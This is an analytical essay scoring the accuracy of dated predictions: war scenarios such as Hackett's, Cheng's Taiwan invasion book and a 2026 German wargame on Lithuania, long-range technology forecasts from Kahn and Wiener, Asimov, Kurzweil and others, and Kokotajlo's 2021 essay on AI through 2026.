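These are only six claims from a long book, and another scorer might choose others. The claim about Poland gets full marks because the Solidarity strikes began in 1980, but it followed a trend, since Polish workers had also rioted in 1970 and 1976. Yugoslavia did collapse into war, though not until 1991 and without a Soviet invasion. The claim about Iran looked like a safe assumption, but the Iranian Revolution reversed the situation only months after publication, as von Bremen points out in *Imagining the Third World War*.

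The break-up gets a 1 because it came more than six years late and in a different way. Hackett expected it in about seven years and it took about 13, which gives a pace multiplier of roughly 0.5. The prediction does not get the highest difficulty mark because the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik had argued around 1970 that the country would split along national lines. Democracy Digest's *How great powers fall apart* quotes a passage in which he expected the Baltic republics, the Caucasus and Ukraine to leave first and Central Asia later, as happened.

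A generous scorer might also give Hackett credit for the coup in Moscow, but it bears little resemblance to the real one, whose plotters were trying to hold the Soviet Union together and failed.

In Hackett's story, the Soviet Union falls apart after a failed war. No such war took place, so events tested neither that claim nor Record's denial of it. They do support Hackett's broader view that the Soviet state was fragile and that its leaders had reason to worry.

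### Cheng and the missiles off Taiwan

Cheng took his date from the traditional Chinese calendar, which adds an extra month in some years. According to a popular belief, disasters happen in years with an extra, or "intercalary", eighth month. The year 1995 had one, and his title referred to it. The book describes a surgical-strike invasion of Taiwan and sold 200,000 copies between August and December 1994, according to *The Military Balance in the Taiwan Straits* (2009).

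In July 1995 China fired at least six unarmed missiles into the sea off Taiwan, according to Asiaweek's *Waiting for war* (1995). The article, in the issue of 11 August, also noted that a bestselling book predicted an invasion that month. Taiwan's stock market fell sharply in the third week of July and again in mid-August, according to the Taiwan Communiqué (1995). More missile tests and exercises followed, and the crisis lasted until March 1996, but China never invaded.

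How Cheng scores depends on how the scorer words his claim. The Global Taiwan Institute's *China's Possible Invasion of Taiwan* describes him as having predicted that China would "take action" against Taiwan by August 1995. Under that wording he could claim a success, because firing missiles towards an island is a kind of action. The Institute still judged him wrong, which is fair because his book was about an invasion. A scorer would also have to decide whether "August" meant the Western month or the extra month in the Chinese calendar, which ran from late September to late October in 1995. The choice doesn't affect the result here, since China didn't invade in either month.

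The invasion claim gets a 0. If the scorer treats a turn to open military threats as a separate claim, Cheng might get a 2 for correctness and a 4 for difficulty. Relations seemed calm when he was writing, and a visitor to the region had remarked a few months earlier that the two sides had "rarely been more peaceful". But almost any invasion story implies threats beforehand, so scoring them separately would give every failed war scenario some points whenever relations between the two rivals worsened. It is fairer to score the threats separately only if the book itself describes a campaign of threats that could have stopped short of war.

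Lin Yu-fang made a competing prediction in a book-length rebuttal whose title called Cheng's prediction dangerous, and he was right that there would be no invasion. Cabestan (1995) reviewed the two together in *Prophecies of an invasion*. He thought they revealed a gap between actual policy and what the Taiwanese public believed about it, and that the argument over strategy had become part of domestic politics.

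Cheng later said in his defense that he had never meant to give a time frame and only wanted to offer a stark reminder of the risks (Taipei Times, 2000). This is hard to accept because he put the date in his title.

### The wargame set in October 2026

Sixteen people took part in the Die Welt game, including former senior German and NATO officials. Nine played the German government and three the Kremlin. The other four played the American secretary of state, the Polish prime minister and the heads of NATO and the European Commission. The teams sat in separate rooms and gave orders in rounds, and referees decided the results under a strict rulebook.

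The scenario began with a truce between Russia and Ukraine in May 2026. Russia then offered Germany cheap gas while gathering troops in Belarus and in Kaliningrad, Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Alexander Gabuev, a Russia scholar who played Vladimir Putin, explained his moves in Meduza's *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days*. His team claimed that Lithuania was blocking supplies to Kaliningrad, used drones to mine the Lithuanian-Polish border, and only then sent in troops, accompanied by aid organisations and civilians.

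In a German wargame, an attack on Lithuania succeeded within three simulated days. An initial force of about 15,000 troops was enough to take the city of Marijampole. According to ERR News' *German wargame simulating Baltic attack dismissed as 'insulting' and 'nonsense'* (2026), the American player declined to invoke NATO's mutual-defence clause, Poland mobilised but did not cross the border, and the German brigade in Lithuania did not leave its base, partly because drones had mined the roads out.

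Russia did not seize Marijampole in October 2026. On 21 October, Euronews' *Geiselnahme, Panzer, Atomdrohung* (2026) reported on another simulation, a crisis involving Kaliningrad and Lithuania in which rebels take the region's governor hostage and want to send tanks over the border.

The game's main premise, a lasting truce in Ukraine, also appears not to have come true. Euronews still listed the war among its current topics that day. Without a truce, Russia would have had far fewer troops to spare for Lithuania. The claims about how Germany, Poland and the United States would respond are therefore untested, and a scorer should leave them unmarked.

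Counting the invasion as a failed prediction would also be unfair. Carolina Drüten, a Die Welt correspondent involved in the exercise, wrote that it was meant to examine what Germany would decide if NATO were politically paralysed, not whether Lithuania would fight. The designers built the paralysis into the exercise, much as Cancian and colleagues built the invasion into their Taiwan game.

People from the region criticised the game on other grounds. Estonia's ambassador to Britain, Sven Sakkov, complained that such exercises treat the Baltic countries as "passive objects", and said that Estonia could mobilise 50,000 fighters at short notice. Lithuania's armed forces said they would not wait for NATO's mutual-defence clause or for decisions in other capitals before responding. Gabuev himself thought that in reality European governments would probably have had intelligence reports and reacted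 sooner. If they are right, the result was too favourable to Russia even with the truce in place. Nobody attacked in October 2026, so the events of that month cannot be used to test these criticisms.

### Did the warnings prevent the wars?

Most of the authors hoped that their warning would help prevent the war. An author who later defends a failed scenario by saying that the warning helped needs evidence that someone with power read the text and changed a policy because of it before the scenario's date. The author also needs evidence that the supposed attacker seriously considered attacking and decided against it because of that change. Minutes of the attacker's own discussions would be the best evidence, but they are usually secret for decades.

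Hackett has the strongest case, at least for the early steps. His book sold about three million copies. The British prime minister James Callaghan gave one to President Carter, and Reagan named it among the most important books he had read. NATO's conventional forces did improve during the 1980s, with new tanks, attack helicopters, fighters and larger stockpiles. Von Bremen observes that these improvements reflected the debates of the 1970s, in which Hackett was one of the most vocal participants. But NATO had other reasons to rearm, including new Soviet missiles and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

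The last step is the weakest part of his case. An American intelligence memorandum of June 1984, which von Bremen quotes, called it "highly unlikely that the Pact would attack NATO under present circumstances". Hackett's defenders could answer that present circumstances included the rearmament, but in his book NATO rearms and the Soviet Union attacks anyway. The military historian Michael Howard wrote in a review at the time that, on Hackett's account, even a huge effort by the West would not deter the Russians. If rearmament prevented the war, Hackett was wrong about how Soviet leaders would react to it.

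Shirreff's timing seems less impressive once you know that NATO's defence ministers had agreed on a larger presence in the east in February 2016, three months before his book came out. That July, NATO agreed to station battalions in Poland and the Baltic states, and they arrived in 2017, the year of his imagined war.

The evidence against the defence is unusually direct for *The Next War*. Members of Congress cited the book in hearings, and the presidential candidate Bob Dole promoted an advance copy, according to the Washington Examiner's *We're Sitting Ducks!* (1997). Yet in his 1999 interview with Pipes and Clawson, Weinberger insisted that the military was still in decline. He complained that the army had ten divisions instead of eighteen, that the United States would have trouble winning even one major regional war, and that reports of higher military spending were misleading. By his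 own account, then, nobody had taken his advice by the time his Korean and Iranian wars were supposed to start, and neither war happened. Military spending rose steeply after 2001, but mainly because of the attacks of 11 September.

If predicted wars fail to arrive even when governments ignore the warning, then peace in the other scenarios is very weak evidence that a warning worked. If a war had a 1% chance of happening in its scenario year, even a warning that removed the danger completely would have prevented a war in only one case out of 100, and the other 99 would have been peaceful anyway. An author who claims credit for the peace therefore first has to show that war was likely.

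A warning can change what people do without preventing the event it predicts. Emigration from Taiwan reached a six-year high in the second half of 1994, and the Taipei Times blamed Cheng's book for a boom in departures, though these gave Beijing no reason to cancel an invasion. It is hard to say how many people left because of the book, since China held its largest military exercise in years during the same months.

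### How often do wars between states begin?

Wars between states are rare, so a score of zero out of eleven is less bad than it sounds. The Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of armed conflicts, counts 95 such wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths from 1816 to 2007, or about one new war every two years worldwide.

The chance for any particular pair of countries is far smaller. The 193 members of the United Nations form more than 18,000 pairs, and most of these have no dispute likely to lead to war. War scenarios are about rivals, so a fairer baseline would include only hostile pairs. If, as a rough guess, every war comes from a group of 100 such pairs, and there is one war every two years, each pair has about a 0.5% chance of going to war in a given year.

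At that rate, the chance that none of the eleven scenarios comes true is 0.995^11, or about 95%. The authors therefore did no better or worse than someone who picked rival countries and years at random. A rule that always predicted peace would have been right in all eleven cases.

The same calculation shows how high a probability a reader could reasonably have given these wars. If each had a 24% chance of happening, the probability of seeing none would be only about 5%. If each had a 5% chance, it would be 57%. The record is therefore strong evidence against treating such dates as likely, but it can't be used to distinguish a 5% chance of war from a 0.5% chance. The evidence is also weaker than these figures suggest, because five of the eleven cases are from the same book, nobody selected the list by a fixed rule, and the Die Welt game was never a forecast.

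Weinberger and Schweizer did get the number of wars approximately right. The Correlates of War catalogue lists five wars between states that began from 1998 to 2007, the same number as the book describes. Eritrea fought Ethiopia, and India fought Pakistan. The United States took part in the other three, against Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Iraq. It invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, 13 days after the book's Mexican war begins.

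## How did dated technology predictions turn out?

Technology predictions have come true far more often than the war scenarios did. In most of the collections researchers have scored, between a quarter and three quarters of the predictions were right. But nearly all of these collections are lists of separate predictions, and most look at least 20 years ahead. *AI 2027* looked about two years ahead, and Kokotajlo's 2021 essay looked no more than five.

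### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright assessed the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). He asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave a 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for "just wrong", and 5 for one that made the expert wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were accurate by that standard.

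That threshold is strict. If seven experts rated a forecast 2 and the eighth rated it 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. A true but unremarkable prediction therefore passed only if every expert agreed that it had come true.

The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication around the world, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and power, and inexpensive missile defence. The experts disagreed most about ambiguous forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

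Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. If so, they were even more overconfident than untrained people usually are on general-knowledge questions.

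Muehlhauser had doubts about this reading because many of the forecasts are so radical and specific. Perhaps Kahn and Wiener only meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a "great likelihood" of arriving, meaning something like a 65 to 90% chance. They would then have expected roughly 60 to 85 to arrive, still well above 45.

He settled on the harsher reading because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every innovation on the main list was more likely than every one on the second, each innovation on the main list must have had a probability above 83%. But they may only have meant that the second list was less likely on the whole, in which case the lower figures remain possible. They were overconfident on either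 reading, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Did Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein do fine?

Arb Research, whose rubric the scoring examples above use, searched 475 files covering about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives these results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, out of all |
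|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average lead time of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 predictions were difficult, purely about technology and definitely dated. Of these, 11 were right, seven were wrong and seven were ambiguous or near misses.

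Asimov, who in 1964 described the world of 2014, impressed Karnofsky most. Asimov expected that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did badly, getting only one of his 17 clearly resolved difficult predictions right. Some of his other correct predictions were safe ones, such as that nobody would travel through time.

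Karnofsky concluded that the overall record was "fine". Leech (2022) was slightly less positive in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, writing that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Karnofsky cared about the question because he had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, and critics had replied that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. He thought even a 50% success rate on hard questions would be enough to take his argument seriously.

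Luu's own scores for professional futurists were much lower. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time in the half of his 1997 book that Luu read. Among the futurists whose predictions were clear enough to score, the business writer Patrick Dixon did best, at 10%. By contrast, the programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. Luu attributed this to Yegge's deep knowledge of software, but Yegge was also predicting only five to ten years ahead.

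Luu raised two main objections to the figures for the science fiction writers. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which Luu counts as misses. The last column of the table also counts all the ambiguous cases as failures, so Luu's method would put Asimov between 35% and 44%. Luu also thought that Arb had marked as right many predictions that were too vague to mark.

One of these is a prediction that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", because this would serve important social functions. Arb marked it unambiguously right. Luu would not have scored it, because a statement that something "may well" happen is true whether or not it happens.

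Luu is right about this prediction, and it belongs in the count of unscorable claims. Arb could reasonably answer that "may well" means "probably" in ordinary English, but a scorer would still need to know what using this ability "to its fullest" would look like. Millions of people make music, pictures and films with computers, and nobody can say whether this is the fullest use.

If six of Asimov's 23 successful predictions were this vague, removing them would lower his success rate from 44% to 37%. A fair scorer would also have to remove any equally vague failures, which would raise the rate again.

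Splitting sentences into claims also affected the totals. In a 1986 book about life on 20 July 2019, Clarke wrote that the descendants of factory robots would move into more upscale jobs, and listed several. Arb split this sentence into at least five claims. It scored undersea exploration, heavy construction, fighting crime and inspecting nuclear plants as correct, and companionship as wrong. So Clarke earned four successes for one idea, that robots would spread beyond factories.

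Luu accepts that the three writers did considerably better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list, even when near misses count as failures. Luu and Karnofsky therefore disagree less about the old predictions than about modern forecasts of AI. Karnofsky expects the modern forecasts to be better because forecasters now spend thousands of hours on them, survey researchers and practise estimating probabilities. Luu replies that a probability is of little use if the forecaster has guessed the most important number behind it. The old predictions can't settle this, because the people who made them didn't use these methods.

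### Kurzweil at ten and twenty years

Kurzweil's 1999 book is useful for studying lead time because it contains predictions for both 2009 and 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, 42% of the assessments of the 2009 predictions were true or weakly true, and 46% were false or weakly false. For 2019, Armstrong collected 3,078 assessments of 105 statements from 34 volunteers, including Daniel Kokotajlo. About 24% of these assessments were true or weakly true, and about half were flatly false.

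The success rate fell by nearly half when the lead time doubled. Lead time may not be the whole explanation, since the markers were mostly different people and the predictions for 2019 relied heavily on one technology. Five predictions were judged false by everyone who marked them, and all five concerned virtual reality or three-dimensional communication. The prediction with the best average mark was that a human underclass would still exist, followed by the prediction that privacy would remain a major issue despite nearly unbreakable encryption.

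Luu objected to adding up individual assessments in this way. About 12% of the assessments for 2019 were "true", but if the scorer averages the marks for each prediction, only three of the 105 predictions (3%) round to "true" and only 32 (30%) round to "false". Averaging moves disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale, so it reduces both clear successes and clear failures. The 3% figure is correct but gives too bleak an impression on its own.

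Some readers suggested that Kurzweil predicted the right developments but got the dates wrong. If all his predictions were ten years early, those for 2019 should mostly be true by 2029. If progress is running at half the speed he expected (a pace multiplier of 0.5), they should be true by 2039.

Anyone who rescores the predictions should check why each one came true. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. Both predictions were false that year but became true in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and offices.

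### Military technology

In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) graded his forecasts from 2000 of how far 29 kinds of military technology would advance by 2020. He had rated each expected advance as "moderate" (an improvement of perhaps a few percent to a few tens of percent), "high" (about 50 to 100%) or "revolutionary" (armies could do important things that had been impossible before). He was arguing against American analysts who thought computers were about to transform nearly every part of warfare.

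| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Unchanged in 2018 | Lowered | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | – | 2 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | – |

O'Hanlon left 19 of the 29 ratings unchanged, or 66%. In a companion paper, he called his estimates "mostly correct" (O'Hanlon 2018). But by his revised ratings, 24 of the 29 technologies made only moderate progress, so predicting moderate progress for all of them would have been right 83% of the time. That prediction would have missed the revolution in computer hardware and software, which O'Hanlon foresaw. The problem was his middle category, because he later moved all eight technologies he had put in it.

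Robotics was the only technology whose rating O'Hanlon had to raise, from high to revolutionary. He explained that he had studied each technology separately and underestimated what small, cheap computers would do when combined with other equipment. The wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001 also gave the American military urgent reasons to develop armed drones.

He also failed to anticipate that computers would make armies so vulnerable to cyberattack, which he later thought might be the most consequential development of the period. This mistake doesn't affect his score, because cyber vulnerability was not one of his 29 categories. A hit rate covers only what the forecaster wrote about, so an author in any of these collections could overlook something important without lowering their hit rate.

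Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti studied a larger group of forecasters, who had written in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), they called the forecasts' accuracy "respectably high". In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put it at 76% or better, depending on how one defines an accurate forecast.

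The slow pace of military development may have made these forecasts easier. Kott wrote in War on the Rocks that a major American weapons programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. A well-informed forecaster can therefore find much of what an army will use in 20 years in today's laboratories or budgets.

### Why the hit rates cannot be ranked

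| Forecasts | Lead time | Who marked them | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | 33 years | Eight experts | About 45% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 30 years or more, often estimated | Arb Research | 44%, 47% and 32% |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | 10 years | Nine volunteers | 42% |
| Kurzweil for 2019 | 20 years | 34 volunteers | 24% |
| O'Hanlon | 20 years | Himself | 66% |
| Military forecasts of the 1990s | 20 to 30 years | Kott and Perconti | 76% or better |

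All of these forecasters correctly predicted some developments decades ahead. Those who wrote about computing and communication often got the general direction right but did worse on the form the technology would take. For example, Kurzweil expected computers to grow more important, but also to disappear into walls, clothing and jewellery. The forecasters tended to overestimate their accuracy. Kurzweil claimed 86%, and Kahn and Wiener apparently expected at least 90%.

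The rows of the table are not directly comparable, so they do not show that military analysts are better forecasters than Kurzweil, or that looking 25 years ahead is easier than looking ten. O'Hanlon could succeed by predicting that ships and armour would improve slowly, whereas Kurzweil's predictions usually required something new to arrive. The markers also used different standards. Kurzweil's result for 2019 is 24%, 12% or 3% depending on how one counts the same marks, a range wider than most of the gaps between rows.

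Rodney Brooks's predictions show how much the direction of a forecast matters. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020), he said he meant them to temper other people's expectations of new technology. Many of them say that something will happen no earlier than a given year, so a lack of progress helps Brooks's score but hurts Kurzweil's. Brooks's predictions run until 2050, and only eight of his 32 yearly reviews were due by December 2026.

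### A story about the news, ten years ahead

*EPIC 2014* is closer to an AI scenario than any of these lists. It is a short film that the American journalists Robin Sloan and Matt Thompson released in November 2004, in the form of a documentary from the year 2014. In the film, Google and Amazon merge into a company called Googlezon, whose computers write the news. Under Arb's rubric, seven of its claims might be marked like this:

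| Date in the film | Claim | What happened | Correctness | Difficulty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Microsoft buys the social network Friendster | It did not | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2006 | Google joins its services into one platform with practically unlimited storage | Google Drive opened in 2012, with limits | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2007 | Microsoft's social network ranks news by what a user's friends read | Facebook started its News Feed in 2006 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
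| 2007 | Electronic paper costs less than real paper | Amazon's first Kindle cost $399 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2008 | Google and Amazon merge | They did not | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2010 | Computers write a different news story for every reader | No such service was in wide use by 2014 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2014 | Many ordinary contributors earn a share of advertising revenue | YouTube began paying some of its users in 2007 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
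| | Mean | | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Another scorer could treat Microsoft's role as a separate claim and give the film a 2 for the social network. The film would then have one success and one failure instead of a near miss.

The table omits two later events because they depend on Googlezon, which never existed, so they couldn't be fairly tested. In the film, the New York Times sues Googlezon for copying its articles and loses in the Supreme Court in 2011. By 2014 the newspaper has gone offline in protest and become a printed newsletter for the elite and the elderly. Counting both events as failures would lower the mean product to 1.4. The real newspaper had about 900,000 digital subscribers at the end of 2014, so a scorer who took the film to be predicting its decline online, whatever the cause, would mark that claim 0.

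The machine that writes for each reader arrived long after the film's date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 18 years after the film came out. The film's timeline was about six years, so the pace multiplier is about a third. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles. In the film, Googlezon defeats its rival Microsoft.

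## How accurate was "What 2026 Looks Like"?

About half of the claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay came true on time, a rate similar to that of the technology predictions above. But Kokotajlo wasn't looking as far ahead, and his field was changing much faster.

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a two-day workshop he had announced in June 2021. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked participants to write plausible future histories of AI, criticise the implausible parts of each other's stories, and revise. He posted his own story on 6 August, with each year continuing from the one before. At several points he used a development that seemed implausible to him because he could think of nothing better, and he expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

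In 2026 Kokotajlo told Collier that events had followed the story more closely than even he had expected. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had gone further in *Introducing AI 2027*, where he wrote "He got it all right" and then listed some exceptions.

### Spicer's marks for 2022 to 2024

Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, marked 35 claims using Arb's rubric in about an hour.

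| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right | Mean correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% | 1.34 |

The last row is the sum of Spicer's yearly figures, which doesn't match his published totals of 19, 8 and 6. He also reported a mean correctness of 1.43, slightly higher than the 1.34 calculated from the yearly figures.

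The share of correct claims fell each year, as one would expect with longer lead times. There were few claims, though, and marking one differently would change the 2022 figure by 11 percentage points. The share of wrong claims was about the same in 2022 and 2023, then rose from 10% to 31% in 2024.

Spicer's mean score for correctness times difficulty was 3.37 out of 10. He compared this with Arb's results for Asimov, which were 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for the product. Dividing the product by correctness gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned credit, weighted by how much credit each one earned. This average is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. Kokotajlo therefore scored higher because he was right more often, even though his successes were on easier claims. Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair, since Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

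Some of the claims were also vague. One claim about 2022, for example, was "The hype is building". Spicer changed several correctness marks after showing them to Lifland. Lifland was Kokotajlo's co-author, so he was not an independent second marker, and he did not review every mark carefully. Every claim that Spicer marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so by his marks Kokotajlo got no easy claims wrong.

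### What Kokotajlo got right

Kokotajlo wrote that by 2023 the largest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and that revenue would cover this within about a year. Training costs did pass $100 million, and by the end of 2023 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, according to Collier. Spicer considered the revenue claim one of the three most impressive in the essay. The claim covers only training costs, and a company can earn these back and still lose money after paying for staff, research and running the model for its users.

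The other two claims that most impressed Spicer were about 2024. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train a model substantially bigger than those of the year before, and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Spicer first checked the second claim against DeepSeek's V3, which had used less than a tenth as much, then switched to xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵, after a reader suggested it. That figure is close to Kokotajlo's, but it only shows that the largest run used at least that much. The first claim is weaker, since Collier pointed out that companies did train some bigger models in 2024.

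Kokotajlo's best technical predictions concerned how people would use the models. In 2021 a language model mostly continued whatever text it was given. He expected developers to have models write notes to themselves, so that each step could build on the last, and to combine many model calls into systems he called "bureaucracies". To buy a USB stick, for instance, such a system might search the web, compare prices and place the order. In the essay these systems are easily distracted in 2024, but in 2025 developers care more about letting models run longer before they answer than about making them bigger.

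This is close to what happened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and other companies released similar models over the following months. Developers now routinely build agents from several model calls, some of which check the output of others, though the name "bureaucracy" never became common.

Spicer thought that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated what AI would be able to do. For example, GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023 with a score in the 90th percentile, according to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). Kokotajlo's passage for that year has nothing comparable, and most of the new apps in it don't work yet.

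### What he got wrong

The prediction that new chip factories would end the shortage in 2024 was one of the two worst misses on Spicer's list. He found that seven factories had opened from 2022 to 2024. Three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, but none could make the most advanced ones. Collier asked whether people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had also written that self-driving cars were not coming soon. That claim was at best partly right, because Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco in 2023, but it supports his point that he wasn't generally too optimistic about physical technology.

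The other prediction Spicer rated among the worst misses was that hype would fade in 2024 and growth in chatbot users would slow. One of his readers thought this was "completely on the money". The two parts need separate scores, because whether hype faded is a matter of opinion, but the number of users kept growing fast.

Kokotajlo also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to become strong enough by 2026 to divide the internet into separate territories ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. In his example, Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" version of the internet with its own email, social network and payment system. People did create Truth Social and Bluesky, but not because of AI, and many left-wing users stayed on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it.

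Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda, but he was unsure by how much, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He thought the effect could be negligible or as large as he had predicted. That uncertainty justifies a partial mark for the propaganda prediction, but not for the prediction of a divided internet, which everyone would have noticed.

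Kokotajlo also made a smaller error about politics. In the 2024 section, he refers in passing to political campaigns "in the lead-up to Harris' election". Kamala Harris did become the Democratic candidate that year, which was not obvious in 2021 with Joe Biden in office, but she lost.

### Right events with the wrong dates

In the essay, AI learns by 2025 to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray each other. Meta's Cicero reached roughly this level in November 2022, about 15 months after the essay came out. Even if Kokotajlo meant January 2025, he had allowed 41 months, so the pace multiplier is at least 41/15, or about 2.7. One important qualification is that, as Kokotajlo remembered it, Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing against an AI. He thought that if they had known, they could have tricked it into giving up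 its resources.

American export controls on chips also came sooner than in the story, on Collier's reading of the essay. A scorer who recorded only "wrong date" for both events would hide that they came early, and might conclude that Kokotajlo had been too optimistic about the speed of AI.

Diplomacy matters more than the other misdated events because the rest of the story depends on it. Kokotajlo expected developers to create agents by training language models on games, starting with Diplomacy in 2025 and leading to useful assistants in 2026. A reader who trusted the essay's reasoning and saw Cicero appear in 2022 would have expected useful assistants around the end of 2023. The assistants arrived about when Kokotajlo had predicted, but developers had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead of games.

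### Marking 2025 and 2026

Spicer stopped at 2024. The later passages might be marked like this:

| Year | Claim | What happened by December 2026 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts | It did in 2022, with the qualification above | 1 |
| 2025 | Developers focus on running models longer, not on making them bigger | Models that reason before answering became standard | 2 |
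| 2025 | Training on games produces agents | Other kinds of training did | 0 |
| 2025 | Safety researchers set traps for AI systems and get confusing results | They did so many times | 2 |
| 2025 | Training a giant model takes a tenth of the computation it took in 2020 | Efficiency seems to have improved much more | 1 |
| 2025 | An AI writes most of a popular post on the forum LessWrong | Kokotajlo and Collier could not recall one | 0 |
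| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | They do | 2 |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Even more do | 2 |
| 2026 | Chips are in short supply | They are | 2 |
| 2026 | AI companions play video games with their users | This did not become a common product | 0 |
| 2026 | AI propaganda grows surprisingly fast | It grew, but apparently less than he expected | 1 |
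| 2026 | The internet splits into ideological territories | It did not | 0 |
| 2026 | Chatbots talk about pain, pleasure and an unjust status quo | Some discuss feelings, but this story did not take hold | 1 |
| | Mean | | 1.08 |

Five of the 13 claims (38%) are right, which continues the decline in Spicer's table. The comparison is rough because the claims and the marker are different. The 13 claims do not include statements too vague to mark, such as that the online environment is "increasingly messed up", or the claim that AI has not yet accelerated world economic growth, because full-year figures for 2026 are not available.

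The chip shortage prediction gets full marks even though Kokotajlo described the shortage as new. He was wrong to think the old shortage would end in 2024, but he has already lost a point for that.

The claim about computation shows how a forecaster can be too cautious. Kokotajlo based it on Ajeya Cotra's forecast of how much computation advanced AI would need, and assumed somewhat faster progress than she did. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later finding that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices but estimated improvements in algorithms at 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. At 200% a year, efficiency triples annually and improves by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, over five years, compared with the factor of ten that Kokotajlo had predicted.

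By the summer of 2026, AI was doing work that Kokotajlo's passage for that year does not mention. *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) described "dozens of esoteric theorems falling to AI". *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) noted that Mozilla had used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. AI has progressed more slowly at video games, which Kokotajlo had put at the centre of his story. In November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store by 2027. Kokotajlo explained his mistake to Collier by saying that processing a game's images is expensive and that a chatbot that can play Minecraft wouldn't bring in much more revenue. He said he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business.

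The claim about chatbots' feelings is the hardest to score. Kokotajlo expected companies to begin with chatbots that deny having feelings, then abandon this approach because users found it boring. Companies did begin that way, and some have since changed their approach. Anthropic, for example, has written a constitution describing the character it wants its models to have. But Collier thought Anthropic and xAI had acted on their beliefs rather than in response to demand, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably given market forces too much weight.

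### Trends, obvious next steps and luck

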